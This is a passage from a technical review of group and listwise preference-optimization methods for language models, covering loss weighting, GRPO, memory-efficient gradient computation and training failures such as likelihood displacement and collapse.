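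The result depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The printed code divides the rewards by a constant before computing the distance, and Mistral's win rate fell from 20.3% to 14.4% when Gupta and colleagues changed that constant from 0.1 to 0.01. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the differences between rewards, so the rewards probably outweighed the implicit scores. The code also multiplies the term by β, which was 0.01, so a response two points from the average gets an extra 0.2 when the constant is 0.1 and an extra 2 when it is 0.01. An extra 2 multiplies the response's weight by 7.4. Gupta and colleagues instead explain that the smaller constant compresses the differences, but compression can't explain a score of 14.4%, because W-MPO turns into MPO as the extra term vanishes, and MPO scored 18.4%.

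### Aiming for a target distribution

In W-MPO, rewards determine how strongly the policy is pushed, but not where it should stop. If the implicit scores of a pair could move freely, DPO would widen the gap between them forever, because its coefficients shrink towards zero without reaching it. The gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by ten billion. MPO has no finite stopping point either. Gupta and colleagues prove that its loss approaches its minimum only as the probabilities of all rejected responses approach zero. In the worked example, the rejected responses include D, which scored just 0.1 less than C.

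InfoNCA, a method from 2024 that the MPO paper uses as a baseline, instead turns the rewards into a target share for each response:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The policy's current share sᵢ is the response's part of the total weight, exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), as in MPO. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, −Σᵢ pᵢ log sᵢ, and its derivative is simple:

coefficient of i = sᵢ − pᵢ

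Training pushes a response's probability up if its share is below the target and down if it is above. The temperature τ determines how concentrated the target is on the highest-scoring responses.

| Response | Current share | Target, τ = 1 | Coefficient | Target, τ = 0.25 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.9% | 22.9% | −0.050 | 43.0% | −0.251 |
| B | 24.2% | 20.7% | +0.034 | 28.8% | −0.046 |
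| C | 13.3% | 17.0% | −0.037 | 13.0% | +0.003 |
| D | 21.9% | 15.4% | +0.065 | 8.7% | +0.132 |
| E | 14.7% | 12.6% | +0.021 | 3.9% | +0.108 |
| F | 8.1% | 11.4% | −0.033 | 2.6% | +0.054 |

With τ = 1, training pushes down B, the second-best response, and pushes up F, the worst. This happens because the target is finite. The shares match when every difference in implicit scores equals the difference in rewards divided by τ. The implicit scores of A and F should therefore differ by 0.7, but they already differ by 0.8. For a single pair, the method amounts to DPO with a soft label, which trains the policy to prefer A to F with a probability of 67% instead of 100%.

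Gupta and colleagues call this stopping point suboptimal because matching the shares doesn't make the policy's own probabilities proportional to the target. But with τ = 1, it is the solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. In that solution, the implicit scores equal the rewards plus a constant for each prompt. If the rewards are right and β reflects how much drift the developer will accept, a larger gap between A and F is a mistake.

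Both conditions are hard to meet. Multiplying the rewards by ten would move the target gap from 0.7 to 7. In the MPO paper's comparison on UltraFeedback responses, InfoNCA had length-controlled win rates of 14.8% with Mistral and 15.9% with Llama, below DPO's 16.6% and 16.9%. This is mild evidence against the approach, but it comes from a paper proposing a rival method and may depend on the temperature used.

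### Several criteria, and targets for images

Responses can rank differently on UltraFeedback's four criteria. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) build one target distribution per criterion and train on a weighted average of them with the same cross-entropy loss. If response A gets 60% and B gets 10% for helpfulness, and the reverse for honesty, equal weights give each 35%, whereas using a single best-versus-worst pair would require choosing one over the other.

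Sun and colleagues vary the weights, λ, during training and present the result as a model that users can steer by changing λ afterwards. The loss as printed doesn't support this. It is linear in the target, so training on random weights has the same expected gradient as training on their average. The model can respond to λ only if it receives λ as an input, for example in the prompt.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method averaged 63.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for DPO and 59.2% for SimPO. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it beat DPO by only one point. The Llama gain comes mostly from two tests, ARC (school science questions) and WSC273 (273 questions about what a pronoun refers to). The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether the model's open-ended answers improved.

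Cross-entropy fixes only the differences between implicit scores. All six could fall together without changing the loss. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, use a loss for image generators that gives each response its own target. They subtract the uniform share 1/N from each target share, where N is the number of candidates, to get a weight wᵢ. The loss rewards high scores for images with positive weights and adds a quadratic penalty:

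L = −Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + (λ/N) · Σᵢ uᵢ²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score for each candidate, uᵢ = N·wᵢ / (2λ). With τ = 0.25 and λ = 1, the targets in the worked example are 0.79, 0.36, −0.11, −0.24, −0.38 and −0.42, which add up to zero. C gets a negative target although its reward is above average, because A's and B's shares are so large that C's falls below one sixth.

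A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of an image, so Wang and colleagues replace the implicit score with a measure of how much better the model removes noise from the image than the reference model does. They report better results than strong baselines on two versions of Stable Diffusion, both in generating images from text and in editing them. The quadratic penalty makes the optimum finite, but it limits only the scores of images in the training list. To limit how far the whole model moves, they must assume that the same bound holds for every other image it could produce.

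### Weights that the model learns

Weights can also come from sources other than rewards. *DGPO* (2026) trains a small additional network, or head, to score how well each response fits the question, and uses these scores to weight the responses.

The training data start from 817 mathematics problems. For each one, a language model writes a reverse question, which gives the original answer and asks for something that the original problem supplied. Another model writes three solutions to each of the two questions. When one question is the prompt, its solutions form the chosen set and the other question's solutions form the rejected set. The rejected responses are therefore usually correct solutions to a different question.

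The head reads the policy's internal representation of a question and a solution and outputs a Beta distribution, which describes both an estimate and its uncertainty. Its mean d is the estimated probability that the solution fits the question, and its variance v measures the uncertainty. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token, the scores are

chosen: ℓ/0.8 + log d − v

rejected: ℓ/1.2 + log(1 − d) − v

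DGPO combines each set with a log-sum-exp and applies a logistic loss to the difference. A rejected solution with d = 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with d = 0.7 keeps 30%. The method therefore penalizes rejected solutions less when they seem to fit the question, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the solution is incorrect and only looks plausible.

Training the head on this loss alone would encourage it to rate every solution as fitting the question. A lower score for the rejected set reduces the loss, and the head can lower that score by raising d, which means rating the rejected solutions as a better fit. A separate penalty therefore pulls d towards a distribution with a mean of one third for rejected solutions and two thirds for chosen ones.

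On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DGPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%, while a version without the head reached 21.8%. DGPO solved three of the 30 problems in the AIME-25 competition and the other two models solved none, which accounts for 2.0 points of its lead over each. Over three training runs, its AIME-25 score averaged 6.7% with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. The evidence is better for the fully trained Qwen3-1.7B, whose average accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.9%. Its AIME-25 score rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, and three runs averaged 25.6% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. But nobody has shown that the learned weights would help with a pool of answers to the same question, where the responses differ in quality and not in subject.

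### Group-relative reinforcement learning

GRPO uses the sizes of rewards most directly. As Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, set out, it samples a group of responses from a recent copy of the policy and normalises their rewards:

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

For the six responses, the advantages are 1.4, 1.0, 0.2, −0.2, −1.0 and −1.4. GRPO moves along the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiplied by its advantage, so a positive advantage raises that response's probability. To limit the step, GRPO ignores further gains once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and it penalizes drift from the reference model.

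The signs and units differ from those of the preference losses, so it is easier to compare how each method divides its upward push among A, B and C and its downward push among D, E and F.

| Response | All-Pairs | MPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% of upward push | 32% | 54% |
| B | 28% | 44% | 38% |
| C | 39% | 24% | 8% |
| D | 42% of downward push | 49% | 8% |
| E | 34% | 33% | 38% |
| F | 24% | 18% | 54% |

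Unlike the other two methods, GRPO doesn't use the implicit scores, so it weights F most heavily, even though the policy already disfavours it, and gives D almost no weight. Sampling new responses from the policy compensates for this, because a response that the policy overproduces appears in more groups and its advantage is applied more often.

That correction disappears when GRPO trains on a fixed dataset. In the MPO paper, an offline version using the four UltraFeedback responses per prompt had length-controlled win rates of 10.1% with Mistral and 8.2% with Llama, about half of DPO's. The comparison shows that normalised rewards are a poor substitute for a preference loss on old responses from other models, but it doesn't test GRPO in its usual online form.

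### What remains of GRPO with two samples

When GRPO samples two responses, the standard deviation is half the difference between their rewards, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. A pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 produces the same update as a pair with 0.9 and 0.8. Like DPO, two-sample GRPO uses only the order of the rewards.

At the start of training, DPO's coefficients have a size of 0.5 for every pair, so DPO and GRPO make the same update to a given pair, apart from a constant factor, any adjustment for length and GRPO's two safeguards. Their updates differ later because DPO's coefficients change with the policy's current scores, while GRPO weights every pair equally and relies on new samples to adapt. DPO can therefore reuse a fixed dataset for longer than GRPO, which needs new responses.

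Averaging two-sample GRPO over all 15 pairs in the pool gives each response its wins minus its losses: 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. Rescaled to the same spread as the full-group advantages, these become 1.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 and −1.5. The rewards in this pool are fairly evenly spaced, so using their sizes changes little. But if F were a broken response with a reward of −2, the full-group advantages would be 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −2.2. Training would then push D and E up, and the difference between A's and B's advantages would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1.

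Normalising also hides whether the responses to a prompt differ a lot or a little in reward. If all six rewards lay within 0.007 of one another with the same relative spacing, the advantages would again run from 1.4 to −1.4. GRPO would then train at full strength on differences that are mostly noise from the scorer. A developer can drop prompts whose rewards are nearly equal, or leave out the division by the standard deviation, though leaving it out makes the advantages depend on the reward model's scale again.

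### GRPO does not need verifiable rewards

GRPO needs a number for each response, and that number can come from any scorer. The MPO paper states that GRPO works only with verifiable rewards, such as a check of a final answer, but nothing in the formula requires this.

Cao and colleagues apply it to role-playing, where no program can check an answer. A judge compares two responses twice, with their order swapped the second time. If the same response wins both times, it gets a positive reward and the other a negative one. If the verdicts conflict, both responses drop out of the update. A winner twice as long as the shortest winner in the group gets half its reward, to discourage padding. A further reward favours responses that differ in meaning from the rest of their group. Cao and colleagues report better alignment and more varied answers than GRPO with ordinary scores, including 30% more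 clusters of meaning per group.

In *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores customer-service and sales dialogues for qualities such as naturalness, consistency and faithfulness to the conversation, and GRPO trains on the combined scores. In a 14-day test on ByteDance's live traffic, the method raised the overall conversion rate in sales dialogues by 16.5%. But when Li and colleagues simply added a reward for correct reasoning to one for response quality, both measures got worse and the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rose from 0.030 to 0.073. They now train the two in separate steps. They rank the remaining rewards by gradient size and weight them by rank, so that small fluctuations in size matter less.

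A weaker version of the MPO paper's claim holds. Any error in the rewards carries over to the coefficients in GRPO, whereas a ranking or a split into two sets changes only if an error is large enough to move a response across a boundary. So a scorer that works for a preference loss may need more checking before a developer uses it in GRPO.

### Which scorers justify using the sizes of rewards

The case for weighting responses by their scores is strongest when the scores come from a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons and then calibrated. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each difference between two rewards predicts a win rate, which a developer can test on human judgments that the reward model hasn't seen. If responses with a lead of 3 win 80% of the time instead of the predicted 95%, their win rate corresponds to a lead of only 1.39. The developer should then divide the rewards by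 about 2.2, provided the same factor also fits smaller and larger leads. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine the overall level of its rewards, so each prompt's average must also be removed. W-MPO and GRPO subtract it, and a softmax cancels it.

Errors in the rewards affect the methods differently. Under the earlier assumption that 60% of the variance in rewards reflects real quality, A's expected lead over F shrinks from 0.7 to 0.42. A target distribution built from the raw rewards would then train the policy toward too large a gap, which a higher temperature corrects. GRPO's advantages would stay the same, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any common factor. But this also prevents GRPO from giving the rewards more weight on prompts where the scorer is more reliable.

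Scores from 1 to 10 from a language model are a weaker basis for weights. The step from 4 to 5 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 8 to 9, and small differences often reflect noise. Averaging several scores for the same response reduces the noise but doesn't make the steps equal. It is safer to use such scores to group responses into tiers, or to require a minimum difference between scores, as the LLM-jp-4 recipe does. With human ratings, some raters are also stricter than others, so a developer should compare responses rated by the same person and use only their order.

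Right-or-wrong checks don't produce scores whose sizes could be misread, but GRPO still turns them into advantages whose sizes depend on the success rate. If one of eight responses is right, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4. If seven of eight are right, the only wrong one gets −2.6. This gives more weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones, which is often useful, but it also magnifies the effect of a wrong verdict from the checker. The share of tests that a program passes is a real amount, but it measures quality only if the tests matter about equally, and they did not in the earlier example of a program that labels multiples.

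## How to fit large groups into memory

With GRPO, a developer can train on the responses in a group one at a time, because the advantages depend only on the rewards. The preference losses are harder to split up. In All-Pairs, for example, D's coefficient of +0.183 depends on the current implicit scores of A, B and C, so the training program can't compute D's gradient until it has scored the others.

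### Why a group takes more memory than a pair

Most of the extra memory goes to activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calculates the activation memory for each layer, and every part of it grows in proportion to the number of sequences in the pass. A layer needs about 34 bytes per token for each unit of the model's width, excluding the attention scores, which modern attention code doesn't store. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a sequence of 2,000 tokens takes about 9 GB. Sixteen such sequences take 143 GB, which is more than the 80 GB on an H100, a common data-centre GPU.

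Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The 16 sequences then need about 13 GB. The model's output adds another 13 GB with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because the program computes a four-byte score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The total of 26 GB would fit in memory beside a small model, but it rises to about 130 GB for sequences of 10,000 tokens.

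When a batch is too large for memory, the usual solution is gradient accumulation. The program processes a few examples, adds their gradients to a running total, frees the memory and continues. Splitting a group carelessly this way changes the loss. If the program processes A with D, then B with E, then C with F, it covers only three of the nine pairs. C is never compared with D, and its coefficient shrinks from −0.169 to −0.126.

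The same mistake lowers accuracy in contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick out each question's passage from the others in the batch. In *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on a single consumer GPU. The right answer was among the top five passages for 64.3% of test questions when they accumulated gradients over sixteen batches of eight questions, and for 68.6% when they used the exact gradient for all 128 questions together.

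### Three ways to compute the same loss

Leng and colleagues compare three implementations of All-Pairs. The first runs all the responses through the policy in one joint pass, computes the loss and backpropagates once. It requires the least computation, but it keeps the activations of the whole group in memory.

The second method lists every chosen–rejected pair and applies DPO to each in turn. Memory holds only two responses at a time, and the gradients add up to the right total as long as the optimiser updates the weights only after the last pair. But each response goes through the model once for every pair it belongs to. The method also works only for All-Pairs, because Margin, Softmax and MPO don't split into pairs.

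The third computes the coefficients first:

1. Run every response through the policy without storing activations, and record its implicit score.
2. Insert the scores into the formula for the coefficients and treat the results as constants.
3. Run each response through the policy again, this time with gradients. Multiply its implicit score by its coefficient, backpropagate, and free the memory.
4. Update the parameters after the last response.

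Write φ for the group loss as a function of the implicit scores, and θ₀ for the current parameters. The coefficients are cᵢ = ∂φ/∂uᵢ at θ₀, and step 3 minimises

L_fixed(θ) = Σᵢ cᵢ · uᵢ(θ)

Since the cᵢ are constants, the gradient of this loss is Σᵢ cᵢ · ∇uᵢ(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient of the group loss is

∇φ = Σᵢ (∂φ/∂uᵢ) · ∇uᵢ(θ)

At θ₀, each ∂φ/∂uᵢ equals cᵢ, so the two gradients are the same. The proof holds for All-Pairs and for any other loss that depends on the responses only through their implicit scores, including the Plackett–Luce loss and LiPO-λ with its weights held fixed.

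For the worked example, the loss in step 3 is

L_fixed = −0.146·u_A − 0.122·u_B − 0.169·u_C + 0.183·u_D + 0.150·u_E + 0.104·u_F

Its value at the current scores is −0.063, whereas the All-Pairs loss is 0.596. Only their gradients match, so a developer who wants a meaningful training curve should log the group loss from the scoring pass.

Gao and colleagues used the same idea earlier and called it gradient caching. Their network outputs a vector for each text, so they store one gradient vector per text, whereas a preference loss needs only a single number per response. The technique is still used for contrastive training, for instance in *AFMRL* (2026), on models of product images and descriptions. When the examples are spread over several GPUs, the GPUs must exchange results once, after the first pass. For a preference loss, they send one score per response.

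### Counting the work for 16 responses

Suppose a group has eight chosen and eight rejected responses, which makes 64 pairs. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and checkpointing adds a second forward pass, so one training pass takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so the developer can compute them once and store them. The table therefore leaves them out.

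| Implementation | Training passes | Scoring passes | Total, in forward passes | Responses in memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pass | 16 | 0 | 64 | 16 |
| Separate pairs | 128 | 0 | 512 | 2 |
| Fixed coefficients | 16 | 16 | 80 | 1 |

By this estimate, fixed coefficients take 25% more computation than the joint pass, and separate pairs take eight times as much. Gao and colleagues found that gradient caching increased running time by about 20%.

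An evenly split group of G responses has G²/4 pairs, so training on each pair separately takes G²/2 training passes. If C(T) is the time for one pass over a response of T tokens, separate pairs take time of the order G²·C(T), while the other two methods take G·C(T) + G². The G² term is the arithmetic on the scores. For 16 responses, this is 64 subtractions and logistic functions, which is negligible compared with a pass through a language model. For two responses, fixed coefficients save no computation, since ordinary DPO needs two training passes and no scoring passes.

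Other ways of avoiding the quadratic growth are approximate. *g-DPO* (2025) applies DPO to protein models, where one experiment can measure 474 variants of a protein, which gives about 112,000 pairs. It clusters similar sequences to remove redundant pairs and shares probability calculations within a group. Training converged up to 5.4 times faster with equally good results, but sharing the calculations can make results worse when the variants differ in many places.

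*On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets extra rejected items without extra passes by reusing log-probabilities from similar users in the same batch. This is plausible for films or books, since an item that one user ignored may also be a poor fit for a similar user. It would make little sense for open-ended prompts, where a response to one prompt usually doesn't answer another.

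### Memory, step time and gradient agreement

Leng and colleagues timed the three implementations on one H100 at several sequence lengths, using a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with gradient checkpointing. They measured peak memory during the forward and backward passes, minus the memory already occupied by the parameters and optimiser, and averaged the step time over five steps after a warm-up.

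The measurements follow the pattern in the table. The joint pass used more memory as the group grew and ran out of memory with large groups or long sequences. Processing pairs separately kept memory use fairly steady but became very slow. Using fixed coefficients kept memory use low and almost independent of group size, though steps took somewhat longer than with the joint pass. The joint pass also ran out of memory under the settings of the main experiments, which used up to 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each.

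Leng and colleagues checked the gradients on a case small enough for the joint pass. They trained all the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B-Base on batches of random tokens, with five groups per batch and two, four or eight responses per group. They tested all 16 combinations of four losses, two optimisers and two learning rates. On the first step, when both implementations had identical parameters, the cosine similarity between their gradients was at least 0.96, and above 0.98 in all but one combination. The root-mean-square difference was at most 0.00012.

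A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, which is more than one might expect from two mathematically identical methods. The likely cause is the 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Repeating the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic would confirm this. After ten steps, the parameter updates differed on average by at most about 4 millionths with the AdamW optimiser, and by less with Muon. The differences didn't grow consistently with group size.

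### Where the method stops being exact

The proof holds only at the parameters that produced the coefficients, so the coefficients are out of date after one update. Suppose the first update moves each implicit score in the example by its own coefficient. D's score falls to 0.217 and its correct coefficient falls to 0.156, so reusing the old value of 0.183 would push the score down 17% too hard. The error would grow with each further step, because a loss that is linear in the scores has no minimum and keeps pushing them in the same direction. The developer therefore has to repeat the scoring pass before every update.

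Both passes must also compute the same scores. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, would make the scores differ unless the program reuses the same random choices in both passes.

Second derivatives don't match either, because fixed coefficients leave out how each coefficient changes with the scores. AdamW and Muon use only gradients, so they aren't affected, but an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss or compares loss values at several step sizes could behave differently.

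### Cutting other costs of a step

A standard trainer processes the prompt again for every response in the group, while *PrefixFlow* (2026) processes it only once. Sharing the prompt this way takes more care in training than in text generation, because every response sends gradients back through the prompt's computation. *PrefixFlow* runs one forward and one backward pass over the prompt and trains on the responses as separate small batches, so it should combine well with fixed coefficients. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) reports that a similar method uses less memory at group sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and produces the same gradients as ordinary GRPO.

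Sharing the prompt reduces the tokens processed most when the prompt is long relative to the responses. For 16 responses of 500 tokens to a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it reduces the total from 72,000 to 12,000. For 16 responses of 8,000 tokens to a prompt of 500, the reduction is only 6%. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) found that sharing the prompt made DPO up to 1.5 times faster on datasets with long prompts, even with single pairs.

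Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, save a backward pass instead. For each pair, they pick one response at random, compute the other's score without gradients, and double the loss. In the worked example, A gets a coefficient of −0.620 half the time and F gets +0.620 the other half, so their averages are the usual −0.310 and +0.310. Steps ran 1.43 times faster than with a joint pass over the pair, but mean accuracy was slightly lower.

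The random version adds noise to the gradient, especially when the two responses are similar. The DPO gradient is proportional to the difference between the two responses' gradients, while the standard deviation of the random version is proportional to the length of their sum. When the two gradients are nearly equal, the signal almost vanishes but the noise remains. A developer could extend the method to groups by training on a random half of the 16 responses with doubled coefficients, which would reduce the work from 80 forward passes to 48. But this would bring back some of the noise that averaging over a group removes.

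Wu and colleagues also reduced peak memory by computing vocabulary scores only at response token positions, skipping the prompt and padding. This doesn't change the loss, so there is little reason not to do it.

### Generating and scoring the pool still costs the same

Fixed coefficients make training on a large group possible, but the developer still has to sample every response and score it with a reward model. This extra work matters more in some setups than in others. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on eight 80 GB GPUs. Generating 512 responses in parallel on each GPU instead of eight cut the time per token 21-fold, but training ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that when models were trained to call software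 tools, updates already took longer than generation with four responses per prompt.

Xu and colleagues therefore generate many responses and train only on the subset whose rewards have the highest variance, which always consists of some of the highest-reward responses and some of the lowest. With this method, GRPO reached its usual peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the saving applies only to the update. In the worked example, a subset of four would again leave out D.

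### Choosing a group size on a fixed budget

Suppose generating a response takes as long as ten forward passes, and the reward model and the reference model take one each. Generating and scoring a pool of 16 responses then takes 176 forward passes. Training adds 10 for one pair, 48 for eight responses, and 96 for all 16. Training on eight responses instead of a pair therefore takes almost five times as much computation, but raises the total for the prompt by only 20%. If the pool already exists, as with UltraFeedback, only the training computation counts, and training on one group of eight takes as much as training on pairs from almost five prompts.

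A developer can work through the choice as follows:

1. Time each operation on responses of typical length: generation, reward scoring, a forward pass and a training pass.
2. Using the longest responses, find how many fit into one training pass. This sets how many to process at once, not the group size.
3. For groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, work out how many prompts the budget covers, including the cost of any pool that doesn't exist yet.
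4. If the budget covers more prompts than are available, use a larger group. Otherwise start with four or eight, since Leng and colleagues saw little further gain from 16.
5. Train briefly with the two most promising sizes and with a well-chosen single pair, giving each run the same total computing time.

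## How training on groups goes wrong, and how to prevent it

An unstable setup can look stable in a short trial run. When Leng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with four group losses and no safeguard, its benchmark average rose from 39.0 to between 42 and 46 within 300 steps. By step 1,139, it had fallen to between 2 and 11. A preference loss can keep improving during such a collapse, so developers need to log other metrics too.

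### Chosen responses that become less likely

The group losses depend only on differences between implicit scores, so all six scores in the worked example could fall by 1 without changing any coefficient. With β = 0.1, each response, including A, would then be about 22,000 times less likely than before.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a DPO step lowers both responses. Write g for the gradient of a response's log-probability. The two log-probabilities change by approximately

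chosen: a · (‖g_chosen‖² − g_chosen · g_rejected)

rejected: a · (g_chosen · g_rejected − ‖g_rejected‖²)

where a is a positive constant. The inner product tends to be large when the responses share much of their wording, because a step that raises one then raises the other too. Suppose the gradients have lengths 3 and 4 and an inner product of 10. The chosen response changes by −a and the rejected one by −6a. The gap between them widens by 5a, which is all the loss measures, but both have become less likely. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be the longer one, with both probabilities falling as a result.

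In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen responses' probability. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but it may go to worse ones. When they trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most.

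The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the loss lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

To find the harmful pairs, they add up the model's final hidden states over the tokens of each response, giving vectors H, and compute

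H_chosen · H_rejected − ‖H_chosen‖²

This has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response in the equations above, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it takes only a forward pass. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher values lost more probability on their chosen responses, while the number of edits separating the two texts hardly predicted this loss. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest values, after an adjustment for length, prevented the fall in refusals. This discards 95% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when more than 15% were kept.

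In the logs, likelihood displacement appears as a falling average implicit score for chosen responses while the gap between chosen and rejected scores keeps growing. The chosen score can rise briefly before it falls, as it did under DPO in *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that read images.

### What the NLL term does and what it costs

The usual remedy is to add the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen responses to the loss:

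L = L_group − α · (1/|P|) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · log π(yᵢ|x)

The sum runs over the chosen set P, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and α is usually 1. A uniform fall in the scores now raises the loss. If the implicit scores are also averages per token, the term adds −α/(β|P|) to each chosen response's coefficient. With β = 2 and three chosen responses, that is −0.167, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.146 that All-Pairs gives A and doesn't shrink as the gap widens. The term takes almost no extra computation because the training program already has the log-probabilities.

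Leng and colleagues trained the Olmo model with and without the term at β = 2. The table gives averages over 15 benchmarks.

| Loss | Without NLL, best validation checkpoint | Without NLL, final | With NLL, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| All-Pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

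Without the term, All-Pairs collapsed but DPO on random pairs didn't, even though the two have the same expected gradient. The optimiser may explain the difference. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a less noisy gradient moves the model further in its average direction. All-Pairs has the less noisy gradient, so it may have moved the model further in the same harmful direction. If so, a lower learning rate would delay the collapse. Training on random pairs without the term can also make a model worse. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way ended at 24.1, below its starting average of 27.9.

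The gains were smaller in online training on mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base generated its own responses. Adding the term raised the average from 43.5 to 45.7 for DPO, from 45.9 to 46.6 for All-Pairs, from 46.6 to 47.6 for Margin, from 45.6 to 47.6 for MPO and from 44.1 to 47.3 for Softmax. These averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect that several runs without the term collapsed after early gains.

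The term's main drawback is that it trains the policy to imitate every chosen response, including mediocre ones. Training on chosen responses alone lowered the Olmo model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 80.6 to 73.4, and Leng and colleagues saw declines at all three model sizes they tried. When the term was combined with a group loss, IFEval scores did not fall and ended between 82 and 84. The risk is greater when the chosen responses are poor, for example when a split at the average reward labels the better half of six bad responses as chosen.

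Filtering can also do more than the NLL term. In the safety experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the fall in refusals, but removing similar pairs raised refusals further. Other remedies change the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a regulariser. When used with DPO, the regulariser kept chosen responses about as likely as before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the divergence used to derive DPO, with good results mainly on one model and dataset. The NLL term is easier to add and has been tested more with groups.

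### Length normalisation and how far the loss pushes

When the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, a long rejected response tends to have a large gradient, which by the equations above makes it more likely to lower the chosen response's probability. Many recipes average over tokens instead, which removes much of this effect but also changes how far the loss pushes the model.

The gradient of a logistic loss is nearly zero once the difference in implicit scores reaches 5. With summed log-probabilities, β = 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens, this corresponds to a log-probability difference of about 0.3 per token. With averaged log-probabilities, it corresponds to 5/β per token, or 2.5 at β = 2. A developer who switches from sums to averages would need β ≈ 18 for the gradient to fade at the same per-token difference.

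In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show that pushing the loss too far can ruin the text a model generates. They trained Llama-2-7B with the Plackett–Luce loss on 5,383 ranked lists of four responses about driving, using average log-probabilities and no reference model. The trained model picked out the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, most of it repeating the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

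The cause was a shift in the model's final hidden state that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. Adding this shift alone to the untrained model lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3 on average. The loss therefore did little to limit the shift. Adding a reference model didn't prevent the collapse. Standard DPO, which stops at about 0.3 per token, did not collapse even with three times the usual training.

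Most of these runs started from base models. On UltraFeedback, only models trained with an unusually small β of 0.12 collapsed within the usual training time. But Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed under SimPO with β = 2.5, a value in its published range, when Li and colleagues trained all their parameters for three times as long. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO's published settings did not collapse, but training it for too long still did harm. Two reward models scored the trained model's answers higher than the original's on 63–65% of prompts after normal training, but on only 33–34% after training three times as long.

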